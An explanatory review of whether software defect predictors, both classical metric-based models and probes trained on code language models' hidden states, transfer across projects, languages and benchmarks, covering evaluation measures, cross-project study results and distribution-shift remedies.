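# Do line-level risk predictors trained on a code model's internal states transfer across projects and languages?

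## What do these predictors measure, and what counts as transfer?

Software defect prediction estimates which files, functions or lines of a program are likely to contain bugs, usually from a record of where bugs turned up before. Testing and code review take time and money, and Zimmermann, in *Cross-project defect prediction*, a set of slides from Microsoft Research, argues that a team should focus its limited effort on the components most likely to fail. Herbold (2017), in *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction*, likewise describes defect prediction as a tool that helps test managers decide where to look.

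A newer kind of predictor uses a language model's internal states, the numbers the model computes as it reads or writes code, to estimate whether the code is wrong, in some cases line by line. Both kinds learn from labelled examples, and it is an open question whether either works on projects or languages it wasn't trained on.

### Code metrics and hidden states

Classical predictors use measurements that people have defined. *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics* (Majumder, Mody and Menzies, 2020) sorts these into two groups. Product metrics describe the code itself, such as its length, the share of comments, how deeply its loops and conditions nest, and how many separate paths run through it. Process metrics describe how the code was developed, such as how many developers changed a file, how many lines they added and deleted, and how much experience they had.

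In Herbold's notation, p metrics turn each file s into a vector M(s) = (m₁(s), …, mₚ(s)). The label c(s) is 1 if the file contains at least one known defect and 0 otherwise. Training searches for a function h that maps these vectors to 0 or 1 and matches the labels as closely as possible; logistic regression and random forests (many decision trees that vote) are common choices. The metrics need not describe the fault itself. A file of 3,000 lines with eleven recent authors may get a high score because such files have often had bugs, and the score is the same wherever in the file the bug is. Across 700 GitHub projects, Majumder and colleagues found that the best models built on process metrics, which describe the code's history, caught a median 98% of the faulty items, against 44% for product metrics, which describe the code itself. A program that a language model has just written has no such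 history.

The newer predictors use hidden states instead. A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or an operator. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, as Klassert (2026) describes in the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms the result. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Every token has a hidden state at every layer. Qwen3-Coder, one of the models in Klassert's experiments, has 48 layers and 2,048 numbers per state, so a program of 200 tokens yields nearly 20 million numbers.

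A probe is a small classifier trained on some of these states. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple probe based on v, the difference between the average state of correct programs and the average state of incorrect ones. A new program with state h gets the score ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖, which is how far h lies in the direction of v. Klassert trains small neural networks and decision trees instead.

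The label is often response-level correctness, meaning whether the whole generated program passes its tests. Labels for single lines are harder to get, because a failed test doesn't show which line is at fault. Klassert has a second model repair each failing program and marks the lines that the repair changed. A probe trained on these labels predicts whether a repair changed a line, which is close to but not the same as whether the line is wrong, because a fault can often be fixed in more than one way.

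A probe works only with the model whose hidden states it was trained on. Each number in a hidden state has meaning only within the model that computed it, unlike a metric such as lines of code, which means the same in every project. Models also differ in how many numbers a hidden state contains (2,048 for Qwen3-Coder and 5,120 for Olmo 3.1). Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use one only on a model with openly published weights.

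An alternative that needs no bug labels uses the probability the model assigns to each token as it writes. A line with many improbable tokens may be worth checking. This token-probability baseline is the natural comparison for a trained probe. If the probe cannot beat it on new data, collecting labels has brought no benefit on that data.

### Why the end of a line

A line-level risk predictor has to give each line one score, but hidden states come one per token. A common solution is to use only the state at the newline character. In a model that writes from left to right, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The newline comes last, so its state can carry information about the whole line and the code above. Yang, Le Goues and colleagues (2023) call this idea a conjecture in *Large Language Models for Test-Free Fault Localization*, and they built their bug finder LLMAO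 on it.

Some evidence for this comes from outside programming. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *SepLLM* that models give a surprising amount of attention to separators such as full stops and newlines. They then had a model keep only the first few tokens, the most recent ones and the separators. On school mathematics problems, this cut the model's store of past tokens by more than half with comparable performance, which suggests that the separators held much of what the discarded words had contributed. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly reports that information about a phrase's emotional tone collects at the comma or full stop after it, and that the punctuation can matter more than the phrase.

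A newline state may hold a summary that does not include whether the line is correct. The model computes its states to predict the next token, and Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* that this makes a property like correctness hard to extract. Their PtTrust system scores lines from newline states alone. A line can also be wrong only because of later code, such as a call that passes a value the line cannot handle, and no left-to-right state at the end of the line reflects that. To address this, Yang and colleagues add two small trainable layers that also pass information backwards from later lines.

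Finding the state at the end of a line can also be difficult. Rozanov (2026), in *Multi-task LLMs for Bug Classification*, points out that tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, often merge the newline with neighbouring characters, sometimes from the next line. The "end-of-line state" may therefore not correspond exactly to the end of the line. Rozanov assigns tokens to lines, then represents each line by the sum or mean of its token states, or by the last one.

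### The data sets

Four data sets recur in this research.

- HumanEval: 164 short, self-contained Python problems, each with tests.
- BigCodeBench: 1,140 Python tasks that call external libraries such as numpy and pandas.
- LiveCodeBench: algorithmic problems from programming contests, collected continuously so that researchers can test a model on problems newer than its training data.
- Defects4J: real bugs from open-source Java projects (395 bugs from six projects in version 1.2.0).

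In the first three, a model writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes the tests. Defects4J contains mistakes that human developers made and the fixes for them. Some researchers also have models attempt the repairs and look for errors in those attempts.

### What "generalises" can mean

An in-distribution result comes from training and test data drawn from the same source. Any claim of transfer needs this result as a baseline, because a drop in performance can only be measured against it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports such a result for one model, using many random splits of one benchmark, LiveCodeBench. A study like this can show that a signal exists, but not that it holds when conditions change. Authors use "transfer" for at least six kinds of change.

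| What is new at test time | Example | Who usually tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Train on Firefox, test on Internet Explorer | Defect-prediction research |
| Later version of the same project | Train on release 1.0, test on 2.0 | Defect-prediction research, as a within-project test |
| Programming language | Label Python lines, test on Java | Some line-level predictors |
| Task | Label newly written code, test on translated code | Some line-level predictors |
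| Benchmark | Train on LiveCodeBench, test on BigCodeBench | Probes for whole-program correctness |
| Generating model | Train on one model's programs, test on another's | Seldom tested; studies tend to fit a new probe for each model |

The two research traditions have thus mostly tested different kinds of transfer. Defect-prediction studies train a predictor on one project and test it on another, as Zimmermann and four co-authors did in 2009 with 622 pairings of training and test data. Probe studies mostly train on one benchmark and test on another. Successful transfer between benchmarks is no direct evidence about transfer between projects, since a benchmark of separate exercises has no shared code base, house style or team.

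Even tests in the same row differ in how strict they are. *Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (2021) counts prediction from older to newer releases as within-project, and Majumder and colleagues test this way when they hold back the last three releases of each project. Herbold reserves the term "strict" cross-project prediction for cases where the training data contain nothing from the target project, not even an old release. Rao and Chimalakonda (2026), in *Cross-Project Bug Localization*, use a less strict set-up for a related problem, finding the file that a bug report is about. They train their transferred models on another project plus about a fifth of the target's own labelled bugs, and compare them with models trained on only that fifth. This comparison shows whether another project's data help a young project that has some labels, but not how well the models would work on a project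 with none.

Yang and colleagues evaluate LLMAO in three ways, only one of which tests whether a trained predictor transfers to new projects or languages. They test it without retraining on 226 bugs from a newer version of Defects4J, in projects absent from its training data, which measures transfer to new projects. For other languages, they train and test new predictors on a Python data set and a C data set. This shows that the method can be used in those languages, but not that a predictor trained on one language works on another. Their main result comes from ten-fold cross-validation on 395 Java bugs, split at random. Those bugs come from only six projects, so the training data will nearly always include other bugs from the same project as the bug under test.

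The terms "task" and "benchmark" also overlap. Klassert treats LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench as two tasks, though both involve writing a Python program from a description. Huang and colleagues use "new task" to mean editing or translating code, which is a bigger change. Their tests on Java repairs from Defects4J change both the language and the kind of code, so a drop in performance there could come from either change or both.

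Changing the generating model can mean changing the model that wrote the code or the model whose states the probe takes as input. A probe fitted to one model can score code from any author, human or machine, as long as that model first processes the text. The same probe can't be assumed to work on a different model's states because, as explained above, the numbers in them have different meanings. A study that gets good results by fitting a separate probe to each of four models has replicated its method but has not tested transfer between the models.

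### How studies score a predictor

Suppose a code base has 1,000 lines, 20 of them faulty, and a predictor flags 50 lines, 15 of them faulty. Precision is the share of flagged lines that are faulty, which is 15/50 = 0.30. Recall is the share of faulty lines that the predictor flagged, which is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.43 here.

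These numbers depend on the base rate, the share of items that are faulty. If the same predictor checks 1,000 lines, 100 of them faulty, and still catches three quarters of the faulty lines and wrongly flags 3.6% of the sound ones, its precision rises to about 0.70, although it is no better at telling faulty lines from sound ones. Base rates vary this much in practice. In Klassert's line-level data for Qwen3-Coder, 1.2% of lines are faulty in a version restricted to small bugs and 42% in a version that contains only failing programs.

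F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. Klassert counts correct programs as positive when scoring whole programs. One of the models, Nemotron, produced 4,641 correct and 663 failing programs on LiveCodeBench, so a rule that calls every program correct would reach an F1 of 0.93.

AUROC avoids both problems. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5, as does the rule that calls everything correct, and a perfect ranking scores 1. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable*, the probe reached 0.842 after a correction for prompt length, so it ranked a solved and an unsolved task in the right order about 84 times in 100. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so a score above 0.5 need not reflect correctness itself. AUROC also has a weakness for line-level work, because it measures the whole ranking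 while a developer will look at only a handful of lines.

The Top-K hit rate considers only the K highest-scored lines, but its definition varies between papers. Huang and colleagues compute the share of tokens on faulty lines that falls within the top K lines. Klassert cites their work for the measure but, like Yang and colleagues, counts a hit whenever at least one faulty line is among the top K.

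For example, a 20-line program might have three faulty lines, containing 10, 10 and 20 tokens. If a predictor's three top-scored lines are one of the 10-token faulty lines and two non-faulty lines, it scores 10/40 = 0.25 when measured by the share of faulty tokens found, but 1 when measured by whether it found at least one faulty line.

The two definitions also differ in their chance level and maximum score. Picking three of the 20 lines at random would capture 15% of the faulty tokens on average, but would find at least one faulty line about 40% of the time. A Top-3 score of 0.40 on programs like this one would therefore be well above chance under the first definition and no better than chance under the second. For K = 1, even a perfect ranking captures at most half of the faulty tokens, because the longest faulty line holds 20 of the 40.

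## What happened when defect predictors were moved between projects?

An early large-scale test of transfer between projects dates from 2009. Zimmermann and four co-authors collected data on 12 systems. Eight came from Microsoft, including Internet Explorer, DirectX and SQL Server 2005, and four were open source: Firefox, Eclipse, Apache Derby and Apache Tomcat. The team counted versions separately and worked with both files and larger components, which gave 28 data sets. They then trained a model on one data set and tested it on another, for all 622 pairs that made sense. (Training on Eclipse 3.0 to predict bugs in the older 2.1 did not.)

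The models used six relative measures. Three were the shares of the code that developers had added, deleted or modified, and the others were changed lines per commit, branching complexity and the number of bugs found before release. Most were divided by the amount of code, which makes it easier to compare projects of different sizes, such as SQL Server (4.6 million lines) and Tomcat (about 250,000).

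A pair counted as a success if precision, recall and accuracy (the share of items classified correctly) were all above 0.75. Only 21 of the 622 pairs (3.4%) succeeded.

Transfer between the two web browsers worked in only one direction. A model trained on Firefox worked well on Internet Explorer, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88. A model trained on Internet Explorer had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of only 0.04 on Firefox, so it missed 96% of the faulty files. Good transfer from one project to another therefore doesn't guarantee good transfer in reverse. The Internet Explorer model flagged almost nothing in Firefox. It may have ranked the files badly, or it may have ranked them reasonably well but had far too high a cut-off for "faulty". Precision and recall at a single cut-off can't distinguish the two.

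Defect predictors did not reliably work better when moved between similar projects. Zimmermann et al. report in their abstract that choosing a model from a project in the same domain or with the same process "does not lead to accurate ...". They ran 375 significance tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, on characteristics that two projects might share. A shared domain raised accuracy but had no significant effect on precision or recall. A shared programming language raised accuracy and lowered recall, while a difference in language lowered accuracy and raised recall.

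Many of the other characteristics also moved recall and accuracy in opposite directions, as one would expect if they mainly changed how many files a model flags. When most files have no bugs, a model that flags more files catches more bugs but also makes more mistakes overall. The team also built decision trees to predict which project pairs would do well. Even the best group in the recall tree reached only 0.728, just below the threshold.

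### Data from other companies

A transferred model can also flag far too much code. In *On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction*, Turhan, Menzies and colleagues used seven NASA projects, including a video guidance system and flight software for a satellite. Different teams wrote the projects at different sites, so the researchers treated each project as a separate company. For each project, they set aside a random 10% of the modules (single functions, in most languages) as a test set. They trained one classifier on the remaining 90% and another on the six other projects, and repeated this with 20 random orderings of the data.

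When trained on a project's own data, the median model caught 75% of the faulty modules and wrongly flagged 29% of the sound ones. When trained on the other projects' data, it caught 97% and wrongly flagged 64%. Suppose a system has 1,000 modules and 130 are faulty, about the typical share in these data. The model trained on local data would flag about 350 modules, 98 of them faulty. The model trained on the other projects' data would flag about 683, 126 of them faulty. The team would have to inspect 333 more modules to find 28 more faulty ones, or about one in twelve, compared with more than one in four among the modules the local model flagged.

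Turhan and colleagues showed these results to five groups of users in the United States and Turkey, and none could accept a false-alarm rate of 64%. The researchers saw a use for such models where missing a bug has extremely serious consequences, as in safety-critical software. On two of the seven projects, though, the transferred model wrongly flagged more than 90% of the sound modules, and a model that flags nearly everything can catch every bug without being good at telling defective modules from sound ones.

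The one exception was KC3, a system for storing ground data, where the imported model did about as well as the local one. Both caught 80% of faulty modules, with false alarm rates of 24% for the imported model and 21% for the local one. KC3 was the only Java program of the seven, and the imported model had learned entirely from C++. A model built on metrics can evidently still work after a change of language, though a single case can't show that language doesn't matter.

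The researchers repeated the comparison on software for a washing machine, a dishwasher and a refrigerator, all from one Turkish company. Models trained on NASA data again detected more defects than the "within-company" models (a median of 95% against 88%) but raised more false alarms (65% against 29%). Each within-company model was trained only on the company's other two products, so by the definitions used elsewhere in defect prediction, these were also cross-project models. Their lower false alarm rate suggests that predictors transfer better between projects from the same company, though three small products are weak evidence.

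Turhan and colleagues also found that a project needs little of its own data to train a predictor. In five of the seven NASA projects, training on more than 100 modules did no better than training on 100. The other two projects needed 200 and 300. They estimated that building and testing 100 modules would take developers roughly two to four person-months. They therefore recommended using other companies' data only as a stopgap, and only after filtering it to the modules most similar to the local code.

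### How often do within-project models pass?

A success rate of 3.4% measures the loss due to transfer only if models usually succeed within their own project, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Zimmermann's slides list six within-project models from earlier work at Microsoft, each built on a different kind of metric. Only two exceeded 75% in both precision and recall. One used the amount of recent change to the code, and the other used the structure of the organisation that wrote it. The remaining four had recall between 54% and 70%.

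Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) ran a much larger comparison in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*. They re-implemented 24 cross-project methods published between 2008 and 2015, most of which adapt the training data to the target, and ran them on 86 software releases from five public data sets. The test was strict because the training data never included any version of the target project. They used ten-fold cross-validation as the within-project baseline, which splits one release at random into ten parts and tests each part with a model trained on the other nine. They also included a trivial rule that flags every file as faulty.

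They then counted the releases on which each predictor met the 0.75 rule, and repeated the count with a looser rule from the literature.

| Predictor | Recall, precision and accuracy of at least 0.75 | Recall of at least 0.7, precision of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Within-project, best classifier | 11 of 86 (12.8%) | 19 (22.1%) |
| Best cross-project method | 4 (4.7%) | 18.8 (21.9%) |
| Flagging everything | 4 (4.7%) | 18 (20.9%) |

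(The 18.8 is an average over ten runs of a method that involves chance.)

So within-project models passed for only about one release in eight. Most of the failures in Zimmermann's experiment can't be attributed simply to transfer, because a model trained on the target project's own data would probably have failed too. Transfer still reduced performance, since the best cross-project methods passed for 4 releases, compared with 11 for within-project models. Under the looser rule, the two perform almost equally well, but they also do almost the same as flagging everything.

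The rule is flawed because flagging every file can pass it, as happened on four releases. Flagging every file gives a recall of 1, and precision and accuracy both equal the share of files that are faulty, so it passes whenever that share is at least three quarters. In one of the four releases, Xalan 2.7, it was 99%. The within-project models also passed on all four, so some of their successes required no predictive skill.

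The methods also succeeded mostly on small programs. On ten releases, at least one of the 24 cross-project methods passed. Nine of those releases had fewer than 100 classes, including one with only ten, and the other was the only success among the 65 larger releases. Herbold and colleagues suspect this is partly because small programs are easier to predict and partly because they are easier to get right by luck.

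Cross-validation overstates how well within-project models perform, because it trains and tests them on data from the same release, whereas a team in practice can train only on past releases. Herbold and colleagues cite work that found double-digit differences between the two approaches, so the true within-project pass rate may be well below 12.8%. They also trained on many projects at once, while Zimmermann's team trained on one at a time, so 4.7% and 3.4% measure different things.

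### A corrected ranking

Herbold and colleagues also ranked the methods by AUROC, F1 and two other measures that balance hits against false alarms. The published ranking put within-project prediction in the lower middle, behind many cross-project methods. If correct, the ranking would have meant that other projects' data were often better for training a predictor than a project's own.

The ranking was wrong because of a programming mistake. The analysis took the wrong output from a statistics package and compared test statistics instead of average ranks. Yuming Zhou of Nanjing University noticed that a within-project model had been ranked below a cross-project one despite having a higher AUROC on all three releases of one data set. Within months, the three researchers published *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017). In the corrected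 ranking, a cross-project method from 2009 that rescales the metrics to match the target project stayed first, and within-project prediction rose to a close second. Training on all the other projects with no adaptation did better than 17 of the published methods. The mistake affected only the ranking, not the counts in the table above.

The corrected results also give a more direct estimate of how much performance is lost in transfer, because AUROC needs no cut-off. On a set of five Java projects, the top-ranked cross-project method had a mean AUROC of 0.77, against 0.79 for the best within-project model. The figures were 0.74 and 0.83 on a set of three projects, and 0.68 and 0.86 on a set of four. The loss ranged from almost nothing to half of the within-project model's margin over chance. These averages cover only a handful of projects, and the within-project figures are probably too high,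 but cross-project prediction stayed better than chance on all three sets.

The choice of measure can also reverse a result. On the five Java projects, the within-project model had the higher AUROC because it ranked the classes slightly better, but the cross-project method had the higher F1 (0.44 against 0.41) because the within-project model's cut-off worked less well.

### What the wider literature found

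Hosseini, Turhan and Gunarathna (2017), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-analysis on Cross Project Defect Prediction*, searched for every study published up to 2015 and found 46, of which 30 passed their quality checks. Some studies found within-project prediction better, while others made a case for cross-project prediction. When the reviewers pooled the studies that had compared the two, cross-project prediction had higher recall and lower precision, as Turhan and colleagues had found on the NASA data.

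This makes the choice of measures important, because a study that emphasises recall will tend to make transfer look good. Of the 28 studies that classified code as faulty or sound, 21 reported recall, but only 11 reported precision and 12 the false-alarm rate. No measure appeared in all 28. Even the best types of model had a median F1 of only about 0.5 in cross-project use. In the mapping study of the same literature, Herbold planned to compare the methods' performance but gave up because the data, classifiers and measures differed too much.

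The answer also depended on the data. According to Hosseini and colleagues, results on two public collections, the NASA data and one by Jureczko and Madeyski, favoured cross-project prediction more often than results on the rest. The Jureczko and Madeyski collection supplies 62 of the 86 releases in the Herbold benchmark. A researcher who tests only on these two collections may therefore overestimate how well cross-project prediction works.

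The review contains some encouraging evidence from industry. In one case, researchers who used data from very different kinds of software reported that their predictor cut inspection effort by 72%, although it was less accurate than a within-project model would have been. The reviewers still concluded that the field needed more research "before trustworthy applications can take place".

### Is the 0.75 rule the right test?

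The rule is much harder to meet in projects with few faulty modules. In the earlier example of a system with 1,000 modules, 130 of them faulty, a predictor must find at least 98 of the faulty modules to reach a recall of 0.75. If it finds 98, it can wrongly flag at most 32 of the 870 sound modules, or just under 4%, before its precision falls below 0.75. If half of the modules were faulty, it could wrongly flag a quarter of the sound ones and still pass. Turhan and colleagues' local models, which had a false alarm rate of 29%, would fail in both cases. One pair of projects can therefore pass while another fails, even if the model separates faulty from sound code equally well in each.

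A second objection is that the rule doesn't match how teams use predictions. A team with time to inspect a tenth of its code needs to know where to start, not a yes or no on every file. Rahman, Posnett and Devanbu (2012), in *Recalling the "imprecision" of cross-project defect prediction*, judged models by how many faults a team would find for the number of lines it inspected. Cross-project models were competitive with within-project ones by this standard.

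A model can rank files usefully and still do poorly at a fixed cut-off. If it gives every file in a new project a score between 0.1 and 0.4, with the faulty files mostly near the top of that range, it flags nothing at a cut-off of 0.5 and its recall is 0. A team that works down the list from the highest score would still find most of the bugs early. The model trained on Internet Explorer, which had a recall of 0.04 on Firefox, might have been such a case, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. When effort is measured in lines, a correct warning about a file of 3,000 lines is also worth less than one about a file of 100, because it takes far longer to check.

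Rahman and colleagues' finding is the best argument against reading 3.4% as proof that transfer fails, but it doesn't show that cross-project models are worth using, since two kinds of model can perform equally well and both be of little help. Herbold (2018), in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, compared 26 cross-project methods from 2008 to 2016 with the rule that flags everything, using two data sets and three measures of cost. Only one method was significantly better than flagging everything, and only on one measure and one data set. The ranking by cost also did not correlate with the earlier ranking by AUROC, F1 and similar measures.

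How damaging this is depends on how heavily missed faults are weighted relative to false alarms. One of the three measures weights each missed faulty file 15 times as heavily as a false alarm, which is the low end of published estimates that run from 15 to 50. Flagging every file misses no faults, so its only errors are false alarms. A predictor can do better on this measure only if it correctly leaves alone more than 15 sound files for every faulty file it misses. In the larger data set, 6,062 of 17,681 classes were faulty. If these classes are treated as a single pool, even a predictor that raised no false alarms would have to catch more than 87% of the faulty ones to do better than flagging everything. A model with perfect precision and a recall of 0.80 would therefore pass the 0.75 rule but do worse than flagging everything.

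That is a severe standard, and it assumes that a team could inspect all of its code. Zimmermann wanted predictions because teams can't. The measure also counts every false alarm equally, regardless of the file's length, unlike a count of faults per line inspected. Another of Herbold's measures, the share of defects found in the top-ranked 20% of the code, better reflects a team's limited time for inspection. No cross-project method was significantly better than the trivial rule on that measure either. However, a rule that flags everything doesn't rank files, so its score there depends on how the benchmark orders tied files.

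Herbold left within-project models out of the cost comparison, so the results do not contradict those of Rahman and colleagues. Cross-project models may be about as cost-effective as within-project ones while neither kind is clearly better than a crude alternative. (Sorting files by size is another such alternative.)

### Where cross-project prediction stands

Models that use metrics to predict defects in files or classes usually rank code in an unfamiliar project better than chance, and sometimes nearly as well as a model trained on that project. Their cut-offs are much less dependable, and they may flag almost everything or almost nothing. A team can't tell in advance how well a model will transfer, because a shared domain or development process doesn't reliably predict it. Turhan and colleagues' results favour training on a project's own modules once a few hundred have been labelled.

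There is less evidence about predictors that estimate, when a developer submits a commit, whether it will introduce a bug. In the review by Hosseini and colleagues, it came from one study by Kamei and co-authors, with 220 predictions based on process metrics. Their median F1 and recall were lower than those for any other group of metrics. This does not show that process metrics transfer badly, because no other study in the review used them alone, and predicting single changes may be harder. Majumder and colleagues found that process metrics did far better than product metrics within projects.

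The newest methods in these comparisons date from 2016 and none of them uses a language model, so their pass rates can't be applied to predictors that take the code itself as input. Some recent work also tests a different case. Rao and Chimalakonda's transferred models, for example, had some labelled bugs from the target project, whereas Zimmermann's team set out to study new projects with no labelled data.

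## Why did defect predictors fail to transfer, and what helped?

In 2012, Turhan used the statistical theory of distribution shift to analyze why transferred defect predictors performed poorly. *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (Chen, Mu et al., 2019) describes his analysis as the theoretical basis for later work on transfer.

Let x stand for the measurements of a file, such as its length, and y for its label (1 if faulty, 0 if sound). A predictor learns how y depends on x in a source project S and applies the result to a target project T. Three things can differ between the projects:

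- The inputs: P_S(x) ≠ P_T(x). The target's files may be much longer, for example. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- The base rate: P_S(y) ≠ P_T(y). A larger or smaller share of the target's files is faulty. This is prior probability shift.
- The relation between code and faults: P_S(y|x) ≠ P_T(y|x). Files with the same measurements are riskier in one project than in the other. This is often called concept shift.

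### When the inputs change

Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues, in *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models*, predicted which commits would introduce bugs in 11 open-source projects. The median commit touched files averaging 77 lines in the email program Columba and 2,524 lines in the image editor Gimp. A rule that flags commits to files of more than 300 lines would flag fewer than a quarter of Columba's commits and more than three quarters of Gimp's.

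A predictor may also fail to transfer because its training data has no examples similar to the new project's commits. No Columba commit had an average file length above 1,371 lines, but more than half of Gimp's commits did. The model trained on Columba had an AUROC of 0.47 on Gimp, slightly worse than guessing, while a model trained on Gimp reached 0.79. The difference in file length probably explains part of this gap, though the projects also differ in other ways.

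### When the base rate changes

Defect rates vary widely, even within benchmark collections. Across the 13 projects used in *A Comparison of Similarity Based Instance Selection Methods* (Hosseini and Turhan, 2021), the share of faulty classes ranges from 2.2% in one release of the text editor jEdit to 92.2% in one release of the logging library Log4j.

Suppose a detector has a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and a team runs it on 1,000 items. If 200 of them are faulty, it catches 100 and wrongly flags 160 of the 800 sound ones. Its precision is 100/260, or about 38%. If only 10 are faulty, it catches 5 and wrongly flags 198 of the 990 sound ones, so its precision is 5/203, or about 2.5%. The team now checks about 41 flagged items for each fault it finds, up from 2.6, although nothing in the detector has changed. In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate π,

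precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

At the lower base rate, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% to regain 38% precision with the same recall. This matters for line-level prediction because the share of faulty lines was close to that base rate in one version of Klassert's data.

If faulty files still look like faulty files and sound ones like sound ones, a change in the base rate doesn't affect the ranking. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a file is faulty as

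P(y=1|x) / P(y=0|x) = [P(x|y=1) / P(x|y=0)] × [π / (1 − π)].

A change in the base rate multiplies the odds for every file by the same factor, so the ranking and AUROC stay the same. Only the scores and the best cut-off change. When the base rate falls from 20% to 1%, a score of 0.5 should become about 0.04. A team that knows the new base rate can easily make this correction, but a project with no bug labels cannot measure that rate directly.

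### When the relation changes

In most projects, longer files are more likely to contain a bug. Nam and Kim (2015), in *Heterogeneous Defect Prediction*, found an exception when they trained a model on a project called Safe and tested it on version 1.4 of Velocity, a Java template engine. The model's only input was the number of lines of code. Files with bugs had a higher median length than files without bugs in Safe, but a lower one in Velocity. The model's AUROC on Velocity was 0.391, so it would have done better with its ranking reversed.

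Kamei and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a model on Bugzilla and tested it on Maven, a build tool for Java. Its AUROC was 0.38, compared with 0.83 for a model trained on Maven. Rescaling the inputs can't fix a relation that is reversed in the target project. A team also can't detect the reversal without some labels from the target, which is why Nam and Kim left filtering out such cases for future work.

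### When projects record bugs differently

The labels may mean different things in different projects. In the NASA data that Turhan and colleagues used, a module is labeled faulty if a verification team found a defect in it before release. Many other datasets count bugs reported after release.

Kamei and colleagues labelled commits with an algorithm called SZZ, which traces each bug fix back to the commit that introduced the bug. Its labels therefore depend on finding the fixes. A common method, which the researchers used for one of their model's inputs, is to search commit messages for bug numbers or words such as "bug", "fix" and "patch". This method classified 86% of Bugzilla's commits as fixes, against 15% of Maven's. A gap this large probably reflects how the developers wrote their messages more than how much repair work they did, and it may have contributed to the poor transfer between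 the two projects.

Public data sets also contain errors. *An empirical study of public data quality problems in cross project defect prediction* (2018) examines the Jureczko collection, the most widely used in this field, for duplicate entries and for inconsistent entries, which are modules with the same metrics but different labels. No predictor that uses only those metrics can label every inconsistent entry correctly.

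### Selecting similar training code

A team starting a new project can measure its code but has no record of its bugs. It can see whether the predictor's inputs differ from those in the training data, but not whether the defect rate or the relation between inputs and defects differs. So most methods for improving transfer address differences in the inputs.

Turhan and colleagues suspected that their transferred models raised so many false alarms because the training data contained too much irrelevant code. A complicated search algorithm, they argued, reveals little about the faults in a function that adds two numbers. Their nearest-neighbour filter keeps only the training modules that resemble the target's:

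1. Take each module in the target project and compute its distance to every module from the other projects. The distance between modules a and b is √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)², summed over the 19 metrics that all the projects share.
2. Keep the ten closest modules.
3. Combine these sets of ten, remove duplicates, and train the predictor on what remains.

The filter doesn't use labels to choose modules, so a team can apply it before anyone has reported a bug. It reduced false alarms on all seven NASA projects, but also lowered recall. On CM1, the software for a spacecraft instrument, the median false-alarm rate fell from 91% to 44% and recall from 98% to 82%. A model trained on CM1's own data had a false-alarm rate of 33% and a recall of 80%.

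Recall minus the false-alarm rate is one way to weigh the two effects. On this measure, filtered data did better than unfiltered data for six of the seven projects, but a project's own data did better than filtered data for six of the seven.

Later results are mixed. Hosseini and Turhan compared the filter with two newer ways of selecting training data. One groups similar modules by hashing, and the other uses a genetic algorithm to search for good training sets. The filter had the best precision but lower recall and F1. Kamei and colleagues found that discarding data from dissimilar projects rarely improved their models. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of many selection strategies whose authors were surprised to find that selection wasn't necessary.

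### Aligning the metrics

Another approach keeps all the training data but transforms the metrics so that the two projects look alike. A simple version is the 2009 method by Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu that came first in Herbold's corrected benchmark. It replaces each metric value m in the source project with

m′ = log(1 + m) + median_T − median_S,

where the medians are those of the logged values in the target and the source. After this step, a typical source file has the same value as a typical target file. With the file lengths from Columba and Gimp, a 200-line file in Columba would count as the equivalent of one with about 6,500 lines in Gimp.

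Nam, Pan and Kim (2013), in *Transfer Defect Learning*, blamed poor transfer largely on differences in the distribution of the metrics, and developed a more elaborate method called TCA+. It first chooses how to normalise the metrics by comparing how spread out the modules are in the two projects. It then uses transfer component analysis to combine the metrics into a smaller set of new features. The analysis looks for a mapping φ that makes the average source module and the average target module as close as possible, which means minimising

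‖ (1/n_S) Σ φ(x_S) − (1/n_T) Σ φ(x_T) ‖²,

while preserving as much of the variation between modules as it can. Without this second condition, it could map every module to the same point. Finally, an ordinary classifier learns from the source modules in the new features and predicts labels for the target modules. Kamei and colleagues report that TCA+ significantly improved cross-project prediction on eight open-source projects.

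TCA+ aligns P(x) but not P(y|x). Applied to Safe and Velocity, it could match the distributions of file length perfectly and the model would still rank Velocity's files the wrong way round. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross Project Defect Prediction via Balanced Distribution Adaptation Based Transfer Learning*, tried to address this with a method that also aligns each class across projects, and weighs that goal against aligning the projects as a whole. It outperformed 12 other methods on 18 projects. However, when the target project has no labels, methods of this kind rely on the model's provisional predictions. If those are mostly wrong at the start, the alignment may reinforce the mistakes.

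### Matching different metrics

The methods so far require both projects to have the same metrics, and many don't. The NASA data sets in Nam and Kim's comparison have 37 metrics and those in a collection called AEEEM have 61, but the only one they share is lines of code. Nam and Kim's heterogeneous defect prediction pairs up different metrics whose values have similar distributions:

1. Rank the source metrics by how well they separate faulty from sound code, and keep the top 15%.
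2. Compare each of these with every target metric using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. Use the test's p-value as the matching score and discard pairs that score 0.05 or less.
3. Choose the set of pairs with the highest total score, using no metric twice.
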